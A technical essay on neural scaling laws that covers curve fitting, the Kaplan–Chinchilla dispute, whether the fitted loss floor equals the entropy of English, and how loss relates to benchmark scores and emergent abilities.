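The power law fit better than the exponential in every comparison here. (The paper's summary gives a ratio of 50 to 100 for the fits against tokens, a narrower range than its individual results.) But the exponential is easy to improve on, because it drops quickly to its floor and stays there. Other slow curves, such as a logarithm or a power law whose exponent drifts, would be a harder test. The comparison also measures how well each formula describes the runs used to fit it, which is a weaker test than predicting larger runs.

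The Chinchilla data show signs of drift. The Chinchilla formula has a single exponent for training tokens, about 0.37 in the refit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the exponents mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had almost half the formula's error on runs left out of the fit. The formula is easier to interpret than the network, but it leaves out some of the structure in the data.

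### Curves with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which the exponent can change. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the floor and d is the position of the break. When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve above the floor is a power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

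The formula can describe shapes that a single power law cannot, such as double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model grows. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, reproduce it by fitting polynomials to noisy data. The error peaks when the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are data points, and adding more coefficients lowers it again. A power law fitted only to models on the first descent would miss the peak.

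The extra constants make the formula more flexible but harder to fit reliably with few runs. It cannot reveal a sharp break well beyond the largest run, because such a break leaves almost no trace in the data. The same applies to any formula, so even a perfect fit over the observed range cannot rule out a change beyond it, and gives no reason to expect one.

### Near-equal fits with different forecasts

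Even if everyone agrees on the formula, the data may not determine its constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed this with artificial data in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). They searched for every set of constants whose fitting error was within 1 percent of the smallest possible. When two of these fits were extended to 300 times the largest training compute, their predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

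Researchers normally start an optimizer from a grid of initial guesses and keep the best result, without knowing whether a better one exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead divide the space of possible constants into boxes and calculate how low the fitting error could be in each box. They discard only the boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit and split the others into smaller ones, so the search is guaranteed not to miss a good fit. The remaining boxes show how far apart the forecasts of good fits can be.

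They also examined four real sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3 runs. For each set, they ran a standard fit from 3,125 starting points, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimization explains part of this spread, since the standard fits had errors between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. But the true ranges could be wider, because certifying the five-constant formula's forecasts at such small tolerances took too much computing, and the team used a local search instead.

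These large factors correspond to small differences in loss. A loss curve is almost flat near its floor, so a small difference in predicted loss becomes a large difference in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, at Chinchilla's scale, a 1 percent difference in predicted loss corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. A forecast can therefore predict the next model's loss accurately and still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a distant target.

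### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In the best-known case of clean lines leading to advice that did not last, Hoffmann's team revised the model sizes recommended by Kaplan's team in 2022. Both teams found that the best model size grows as a power of compute, but Pearce and Song give the exponent as 0.73 for Kaplan's team and 0.50 for Hoffmann's. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text, while 0.50 implies about 32 times as much of each.

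*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares choosing model size and amount of training to setting up a telescope. Model size is the aperture and the amount of training is the exposure time, and increasing either brings out finer detail. OpenAI built GPT-3 when the 2020 advice prevailed. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

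Hoffmann's team suspected that the discrepancy arose because Kaplan's team had not matched its learning rate schedule to the length of each run, which raises the loss. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) objected in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that nobody had shown this changes the exponent. They analysed more than 900 training runs and found other causes. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay on the dispute, lists three: Kaplan's team left the network's output layer out of its compute count, kept small models in warm-up for too much of their training, and did not retune the optimizer settings for each scale. After correcting these, Porian's team reproduced the Chinchilla result even with a constant learning rate.

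Pearce and Song attribute much of the discrepancy to how the two teams counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out of N, and Hoffmann's included it. The table holds most of a small model's parameters but only a small share of a large one's, so leaving it out stretches the horizontal axis at the small end. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models of different widths on web text. From the narrowest to the widest, the parameters outside the table grow about 1,000-fold by the usual approximation, while the total grows only about 60-fold for the same networks and losses.

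Those models reproduced the disagreement. When the embedding table was left out of the parameter count, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When it was included, the best model size and amount of training text grew at nearly equal rates, as in the Chinchilla study, without any change to the learning-rate schedule. Barkeshli's team suggests that the other factors may matter more in deeper networks, which would reconcile the explanations.

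The episode became a public controversy in 2026. Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language-model optimization at OpenAI, called the problem in the 2020 study a bug. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, published in July 2026, he admitted that he had missed it too and asked for a corrective note on the paper. Articles that spread on Chinese social media turned this into a story about a trillion dollars of wasted compute. "Bug" is a fair word for a faulty compute count, but less so for the choice to exclude embeddings, which Kaplan's team made openly. Readers could not have detected either from how straight the lines were, because a consistent distortion can change a line's slope and leave it almost straight.

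The Chinchilla advice has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) altered the models' parameter counts in four ways to see how wrong they could be before the main results changed. The results survived sizable errors, but additive errors, or errors that varied systematically with model size, could tilt the otherwise flat trend in tokens per parameter. The advice still only addresses training compute. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, to save on running costs. The revisions changed how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, but larger budgets continued to lower the loss.

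### Theories that explain the exponent

One reason to call these curves laws is that the 2020 compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, a range few empirical relations in engineering match. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, is more impressed that the laws carry over from one technical regime to another. He explains this by treating compute in the formula as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that leaves out most details of how a machine does it.

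A theory that predicted the exponent from something other than training runs would make an even stronger case. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the case in which the amount of text is the only bottleneck. It uses two properties of text. The correlation between tokens shrinks with the distance n between them as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token falls toward its limit as n^(−γ) when the n preceding tokens are known.

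A model that has seen P tokens can detect a correlation only if it stands out from random noise, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest distance over which the model can learn anything useful:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More text lets the model use context from further back. If it quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss depends only on the uncertainty that remains at n*. Substituting n* into n^(−γ) gives

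L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team tested the prediction on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The measured ranges are 95 percent intervals, first for the five smallest amounts of text and then for all fitted points.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured, five points | Measured, all fitted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
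| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |

The agreement is good, particularly because nobody adjusted a constant to produce it, but it is not perfect. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts downward as more text is added, until its interval barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail once n* approaches the longest input the model can read. The fits also use straight lines on log-log axes without subtracting a floor, and neglecting a floor would cause a similar drift. The prediction depends partly on neural networks, because counting every possible context is infeasible and γ is instead estimated from the losses of trained models. The tests reach back only a few tens of tokens, while current models read inputs of more than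 100,000.

Other researchers derive power laws from different causes. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* starts from the network. A model has to represent far more features than its width (the length of its internal lists of numbers) has room for, so the features interfere with each other. This interference adds a term to the loss that is inversely proportional to width. Another term falls as additional layers average out errors.

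In the random-walk experiment, the loss followed a power law even though the data had none, which complicates any account based on the data alone. A program that counted transitions between nodes would have a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1, whereas the transformers' exponent for data averaged about 0.75. These theories do not necessarily conflict, since several mechanisms can produce power laws. But a straight line is not enough to identify the mechanism, which determines where the line should end.

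### Moore's law and the laws of physics

*Scaling Law Skepticism*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, notes that Moore's law is an observation about an industry and not a law of nature. It quotes Mark Liu, a former chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, who called it a "shared optimism". Gordon Moore changed the rate in 1975, from a doubling every year to one every two years. His law predicts what companies will achieve by a given date, so it depends on their continued investment. A scaling law instead gives the loss that a run of a certain size would have under a fixed recipe, whether or not anyone pays for that run.

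Physicists use the word "law" both for relations with no known exceptions, such as conservation of energy, and for approximations. Under Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, but this fails when the force is too great, and the constant differs between materials. A relation can therefore be called a law even if it is approximate and holds only over a limited range. However, physicists can usually explain why an approximation like Hooke's law works and where it stops working, and researchers have only begun to explain scaling laws in this way.

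A comparison with physics can also help identify which parts of a scaling law are general. Very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition, such as the point where a magnet loses its magnetism, even if their transitions happen at different temperatures. Physicists say that such materials belong to one universality class. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks may form a similar class, in which the text determines the exponent for data and the constant factors vary with the architecture.

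Early evidence suggests that the exponent for data is more stable than the exponent for model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues changed the rule for scaling a network's initial values and learning rates with its width, the exponent for model size on web text rose from about 0.35 to 0.5. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 across their language experiments, from token pairs to real text. That is well above the 0.14 to 0.19 in Cagnetta's tests, though the comparison is loose because Barkeshli's fits include a floor and hold the model size fixed. If the pattern holds at larger scales, there will be a stronger case for treating the exponent for data as a law than the exponent for model size, which a change of training recipe can alter.

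## Whether the irreducible loss is the entropy of language

The loss predicted by the published Chinchilla formula levels off at a constant, E, of 1.69 nats per token. People often read E as the entropy of language, meaning the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even for a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor's loss would equal this entropy exactly, but E is extrapolated from a few hundred small models and equals the entropy only under conditions that real training runs don't meet.

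### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose that after a certain stretch of text the next token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. The entropy of this choice is the average of −ln p over the outcomes:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.802 nats

A model that knows these probabilities has an average loss of 0.802 nats here. A model that assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead has a higher one:

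−(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.887 nats

The gap of 0.085 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. In general, if p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, then −ln q = −ln p + ln(p/q). Averaging both sides over tokens that follow p gives

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) is the entropy. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the average of ln(q/p) is at most the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, which is zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. On text it has not seen before, no model can have an expected loss below the entropy.

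The Chinchilla formula also splits the loss into a constant and a part that shrinks, so the two equations can appear to match term by term. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) matched them this way for images, video and mathematics problems, treating the fitted floor as an estimate of the entropy and the reducible loss as an estimate of the divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor with the entropy of the next token given its context. In biology, *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) converts a floor fitted to 18 runs into a preliminary estimate of about 2.30 bits of uncertainty per hidden measurement.

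### What the match requires

Henighan and colleagues stated their main assumption, that as the data, and then the model and compute, grow without limit, the transformer will reproduce the true distribution exactly. The fitted curve also has to keep its shape all the way to that limit. In their favour, they found that a power law plus a constant still fit when the reducible loss was much smaller than the irreducible loss. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, they estimated that models with a billion parameters were within a few nats per image of perfect.

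Their own results also provide a test. A dataset has only one entropy, so if the floor is that entropy, fits against model size and against compute should give the same value. The table shows both floors, in nats per token.

| Data | Floor from model size | Floor from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Images compressed to 256 tokens | 3.99 | 4.09 |
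| Images compressed to 1,024 tokens | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The floors for uncompressed images agree almost exactly, but those for mathematics differ by a factor of two. Henighan's team suspected that a training setting called weight decay had distorted the compute fit. The mathematics test also violates the main assumption, because more training data would not guarantee perfect predictions on a harder kind of problem. For language, the team fitted a power law with no floor and said it could not meaningfully estimate the entropy even from the largest models of the time.

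The assumption fails for text partly because a model sees only a limited number of earlier tokens, and knowing more of the text can only lower the average uncertainty about the next token. Cagnetta and colleagues use this fact in their theory, treating the loss at each context length as an upper bound on the entropy at that length. The training loss is also an average over positions, including the first few tokens of each passage, where the model has almost no context. Even a perfect model's loss would therefore be an average of the entropies at many context lengths, none longer than its window.

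A model may also fail to predict text that the preceding text fully determines. For example, a web page might print a file followed by its cryptographic hash, a string of digits computed from the file. Anyone who runs the calculation can predict every digit, so the hash adds no entropy. A transformer that does a fixed amount of work per token would probably do no better than chance, which gives a loss of 4 bits per hexadecimal digit. Making the network wider or training it on more pages is unlikely to help much, so a scaling fit would count this loss as irreducible even though it isn't entropy.

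The irreducible loss is also specific to one collection of text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo measured several large public models on two samples of English web pages, one from 2019 and one from August 2026, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). Each model's loss per byte was 15 to 18 percent lower on the 2026 pages. Loss on two reasonable samples of the English web can therefore differ by more than most estimates of how much further loss can fall. The gap doesn't mean that English has become more predictable, because the team had filtered the 2026 sample to keep long passages of prose.

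### From nats per token to bits per letter

Comparing loss floors from different tokenizers requires a unit that does not depend on tokens, such as bits per character. The published Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits per token. If we assume 4.5 characters per token for illustration, this is 0.54 bits per character. It would be 0.61 at 4 characters per token and 0.49 at 5.

Claude Shannon made the classic estimates of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon showed people part of a text and asked them to guess the next letter until they got it right. Surprising letters took more guesses than predictable ones, and the record of guesses contains the same information as the text. From how often people needed one guess, two guesses and so on, Shannon calculated that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the reader knows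 the previous 100 letters.

The Chinchilla figure of 0.54 is reassuringly close to this range. It falls just below the range but does not contradict it, because the two estimates measure the unpredictability of different things. Shannon's alphabet had 26 letters and a space, with no capitals, digits or punctuation. The Chinchilla models could see far more than 100 letters of context, and their training mixture included computer code and web pages as well as books.

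### How much the constant moves

Besiroglu and colleagues refit the Chinchilla data and raised E from 1.69 to 1.82, or from 0.54 to 0.58 bits per character at the same ratio. They estimated the uncertainty by fitting the formula to 4,000 random resamples of their 240 data points, which gave a standard error of 0.03 nats. The published floor, which came from the faulty fitting routine, is about four standard errors below theirs. The 0.03 is a best case because it assumes that the formula itself is correct.

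Refitting the law to new samples of runs can change the estimated floor much more. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They repeatedly fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their floors varied widely. The team concluded that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the loss has visibly started to level off.

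The choice of floor can also change which transformer design appears better. Lourie's team compared a pre-norm version, which places normalization layers before each block of computation, with a post-norm version, which places them after. These layers keep the network's internal values in a stable range. When each version had its own floor, the fitted curves showed post-norm overtaking pre-norm at sizes beyond any the team had tested. Pre-norm stayed ahead in the fits with a shared floor. Both kinds of fit predicted the losses of larger, held-out models about equally well.

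If the irreducible loss were the entropy of language, the version with a shared irreducible loss would be the right one, because both designs learned from the same text. But the data could not confirm this, and a real difference between the designs' irreducible losses would look the same as noise. The team favoured pre-norm partly because it performed better in the range where the laws are most reliable.

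Seemingly minor fitting choices can matter too. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that on Meta's Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 starting points reached a better fit than one from 3,125. The choice of formula has a larger effect. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while Farseer, a newer formula that can approach zero, gave a floor close to zero.

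The paper argues that a near-zero loss floor is reasonable for models with long contexts. In a finite collection of code, a long enough opening appears only once, so only one token follows it and the measured uncertainty is zero. This argument is limited because it describes the entropy of a fixed collection, which a large enough model could memorise. A person writing a new program could still continue the same opening in several ways. Anyone who gives a figure for the entropy of text has to decide whether they mean the entropy of a fixed collection or of newly written text.

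### A floor that a model had already beaten

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how much of a model's reducible loss comes from gaps in its knowledge that disagreement among similar models could reveal. They needed a value for the floor but had no direct way to measure it, so they estimated it from 28 sets of public models in five families. They fitted a single floor for all the families, then tried other values and kept those with a fitting error close to the minimum.

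The best value for the floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and the fit alone allowed values from 0.260 to 0.352. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had achieved a loss of 0.334 on the same text. The floor cannot be higher than a loss a model has reached, so the team cut the range off at 0.334.

Even after the cut, the range is too wide to show how much improvement remains. If the floor is 0.260, 22 percent of the DeepSeek model's loss is still reducible. At the best-fitting floor, 5 percent is reducible, and at the top of the range, none is. The team calls uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of its results. One of its main findings is that groups of models capture a growing share of the missing knowledge as models get larger. This finding holds throughout the range but reverses for public models if the floor is zero.

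The next table gives these estimates in bits per character. One byte is counted as one character, which is nearly true for English, and Chinchilla is assumed to have 4.5 characters per token.

| Estimate | Text and context | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Printed English, 100 earlier letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Chinchilla floor, published | DeepMind's training mixture | 0.54 |
| Chinchilla floor, refitted | DeepMind's training mixture | 0.58 |
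| Floor range used by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.38 to 0.48 |
| Floor range used by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.59 to 0.64 |

The last two rows come from the same paper but do not overlap, because the text differs and the context is shorter in the last row. The DeepSeek model's measured loss of 0.48 bits is also lower than both Chinchilla floors. Those floors therefore can't be a lower limit for English in general, though they could still be correct for their own text.

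### Text that keeps getting more predictable

Shannon thought that the uncertainty per letter levelled off at around 100 letters of context. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted a continuing decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier letters. If he was right, a reader who knew enough of a text could predict each new letter almost perfectly. Guessing games with people could not settle the question because they covered only short contexts.

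Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the code length, the loss at a given amount of context, converted to characters. For passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, the code length was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tested, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The decline was much slower than the trend at short distances suggests, so it supports Hilberg's general idea better than his specific rate.

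Genre also matters. Poems had longer code lengths than web pages or Wikipedia articles and seemed to reach a real plateau, while the other two kept getting more predictable. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to poetry itself or to the amount of similar text in each model's training data. The same problem affects any estimate of this kind, because a model's code length for a passage it has memorised can fall below the true entropy.

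Scheibner's team also tested the long-range pattern without a language model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance in the text. The web pages supported the pattern, since a character still carried a small amount of information about characters thousands of places away. Part of the decline in code length came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict with near certainty once it had read enough. These tokens plausibly come from repeated material, such as a name or phrase from earlier in the document.

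A match between the average uncertainty in a model's own predictions and its code length doesn't show that the model is close to the true entropy. Three of the four models had this match at long contexts. Perfect predictions would produce it, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that any calibrated model has it too (a model is calibrated if the things it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time). For example, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would have the same match, despite predicting very badly.

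So there may be no single entropy of English. An estimate is meaningful only for a specified kind of text, alphabet and amount of context, and for some kinds of text the entropy per symbol might even be zero with unlimited context. Long documents would still not be fully predictable, because their total information would keep growing with length, though less than proportionally. The data cannot yet settle the question. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so a trend over measurable lengths may not hold in the limit.

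### A floor without randomness

Sparse autoencoders show that a fit can need a floor even when there is no entropy for it to represent. Researchers use these small networks to study a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally. The autoencoder approximates each list by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary, and its loss is the reconstruction error. The input is also the correct answer, so chance plays no part. With a large enough dictionary, the error could come arbitrarily close to zero even if each list were rebuilt from a single entry, because the dictionary could hold an entry pointing in almost exactly the right direction for every list.

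Yet when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to such networks in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), adding a constant floor substantially improved the fit. They were not sure why there should be a floor, but suggested that some of the activations might have so little structure that the error on them falls with an exponent close to zero.

A loss term that shrinks very slowly is very hard to distinguish from a true constant. If part of the loss shrinks as compute to the power −0.01, a millionfold increase in compute removes only 13 percent of it, and a fit would count nearly all of it as irreducible. The loss of language models could have a similar component, caused by rare facts and difficult inferences that the models learn extremely slowly. The fit would count this component as irreducible too, even though a better method might reduce it quickly.

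### Barnett's forecasting method

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed the direct approach, a method of forecasting powerful AI that relies on treating E as the entropy of language. The method estimates how much text a model can write before a judge can tell that a person did not write it. Barnett argued that a model whose writing passes for a researcher's across an entire scientific paper could do much of a researcher's work.

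If E is the entropy, the reducible loss is the divergence between human text and the model's predictions, which determines how quickly an ideal judge can tell them apart. Each token of human text adds, on average, that many nats of evidence that a person wrote it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.16 nats, so the judge needs about 30 tokens. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper, a model's reducible loss would have to be 0.00046 nats. The scaling law then gives the compute for that loss. Barnett also allowed for human judges needing more text than an ideal one, which lowers the compute required.

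The target is so close to the floor that the compute estimate depends heavily on the fitted constants. Without the allowance for human judges, the published Chinchilla constants give about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, and the refitted ones give about 9 × 10^37, some 3,000 times less. Neither is a sensible forecast on its own, since both extend the formula many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

A more basic objection is that E may not be the entropy. Suppose the true entropy is 0.05 nats per token below E, perhaps because the models have short contexts. The divergence then stays above 0.05 nats however much compute the developer uses, so an ideal judge never needs more than about 92 tokens. The method would still give a finite compute estimate for the 10,000-token target, although no model on that curve could reach it. If the fitted E is too low instead, the method overstates the compute.

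The defence of the method is that it gives an upper bound. A model might do useful research without imitating a researcher's writing so closely, in which case it would need less compute than the formula suggests. This is a good answer to the complaint that perfect imitation is an unnecessarily high standard, but if E is above the entropy, the true requirement could be higher than the calculated bound. Barnett later co-wrote the Chinchilla refit. In their summary of it, Besiroglu and colleagues listed Epoch's upper bound on the compute needed to replace human researchers among the work that had used the old constants, and said many such results might need revision.

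### Human-level prediction and the limits of intelligence

The entropy of language is the loss of an ideal predictor, and people are far from ideal at predicting text. Another common mistake is therefore to treat E as human-level loss and conclude that a model close to it predicts text about as well as a person. Shannon's upper figure of 1.3 bits per letter is the code length that follows from human guesses. The models in Scheibner's study did better with the same 100 characters of context, even though they had to choose among 93 characters and Shannon's subjects among only 27. The passages were different, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but language models surpassed people at guessing the next piece of text well before they could match them at most intellectual work.

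E depends on how random the text is, which has little to do with how much skill it takes to predict the rest, so E should also not be read as an upper limit on intelligence. A record of fair coin flips has an entropy of 0.69 nats per flip, and a trivial program can achieve that loss. A collection of correct proofs might have a much lower entropy, and reaching a loss that low could take more mathematical ability than any person has.

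A model whose loss is close to the floor may still have many useful things to learn from the data. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to name the objects in pictures, performance kept improving with model size even after the original loss had begun to flatten near its floor. The floor also applies only to predicting a fixed body of text. A model later trained to solve problems, with a reward for correct answers, has a different objective that E does not limit.

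## From lower loss to better task performance

Developers measure loss, but users care whether a model can answer a question or write a program that runs. Several steps connect lower loss to better performance on such tasks. For a task score to improve, the drop in average loss over all text has to include a drop on the tokens the task depends on. That raises the probability of the right answer, which may raise the score. A smooth change at one step can produce a plateau or a jump at the next. Lower loss usually comes with better scores, but the loss curve alone does not show how much the scores will improve or when they will do so.

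### From average loss to the tokens that matter

Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in a text are answers to sums, and the probability a model gives each correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.016 nats. That is less than 1 percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss, so a large gain in arithmetic would barely show on a loss curve. The average could also fall by the same amount because the model got slightly better at everything except arithmetic.

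*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the loss on an answer can differ from the average loss. First, some documents are harder to predict than others. Second, if the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary between models with the same training loss.

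Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability Salience Vector* that public models with the same average loss per character could have quite different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They then gave each token in 550 sample texts its own weight, and adjusted the weights until the weighted loss matched the benchmark scores of the smaller models in each series. The same weights predicted the larger models' scores with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical miss of about three percentage points. So the individual token losses contain information that is lost in the average. But the method needs benchmark scores to set the weights, so it cannot forecast scores on a task that nobody has tested yet.

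In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual method, an S-shaped curve fitted to the average loss. The comparison is uneven because only the network received earlier scores and only the curve received the true future loss. A comparison between versions of the network is more telling. On eight of ten well-known benchmarks, a version given only average probabilities did worse than one given no probabilities.

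### From the tokens to the score

The probability of getting a one-token answer right is e^(−loss). In a longer answer, every token has to be right, so the probabilities multiply. If each of ten tokens has probability p, given that the earlier ones are correct, the whole answer has probability p^10. The table shows the effect on exact match, a metric that gives credit only when the whole answer is correct.

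| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 74% |

Between 0.50 and 0.70, the model gains 20 points of per-token accuracy, yet exact match on ten tokens stays below 3 percent. On a test of 100 questions, a model at 0.50 has about a 91 percent chance of scoring zero, so a chart would show a plateau. Between 0.80 and 0.95 it gains only 15 points, and exact match rises from 11 to 60 percent. With 30-token answers, the same gain takes the score from almost nothing to 21 percent. (The same multiplication applies to long tasks with many steps.)

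How sudden the rise looks also depends on how fast the answer tokens improve. Suppose their loss has no floor and falls with compute at the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.50 to 0.80 then takes about 580 times the compute, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 takes nearly 4,000 times. On a log-x chart, exact match on ten tokens gains about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute over the first range and about 14 over the second, so the curve steepens gradually. If a score rises sharply within a single tenfold increase in compute, something else must be involved, such as a loss on the answer tokens that falls much faster than the average.

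A threshold can also produce a sudden jump in a benchmark score. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives a minimal example. A hidden score z = a log s + b rises steadily with scale s, while the benchmark records 1 if z is above some threshold and 0 if it is below. The recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 although the hidden score has no break.

A real benchmark mixes questions with different thresholds, and its score rises more sharply when those thresholds are closer together. Suppose the thresholds are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is a fifth of what z gains from a tenfold increase in scale, the score rises from 1 to 99 percent over just under one order of magnitude of scale. If the standard deviation equals the whole gain, the same rise takes more than four and a half orders of magnitude.

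### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jumps of this kind became a research topic in 2022. That year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until the score jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

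A plateau in task performance can wrongly suggest that more scale won't help. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

Wei's team already suspected that the choice of metric partly explained the jumps. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving at model sizes where scores were still near chance. They considered metrics at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue.

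*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that, for a given task, model family and set of outputs, apparent emergence comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce jumps, while linear or continuous ones produce smooth, predictable curves. The paper's clearest example is addition. As Quanta Magazine explained, larger models got more and more of the digits right, so a metric that counted correct digits showed gradual progress where exact match had shown a leap.

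Critics replied that people often care about the metric that shows the jump. A program that fails its tests is of little use even if most of its tokens are correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that smooth metrics may partly reflect hindsight, since researchers tend to find them only after seeing a jump on the natural metric. A smooth metric helps forecasters only if they have it before the jump and know how it relates to the score that matters.

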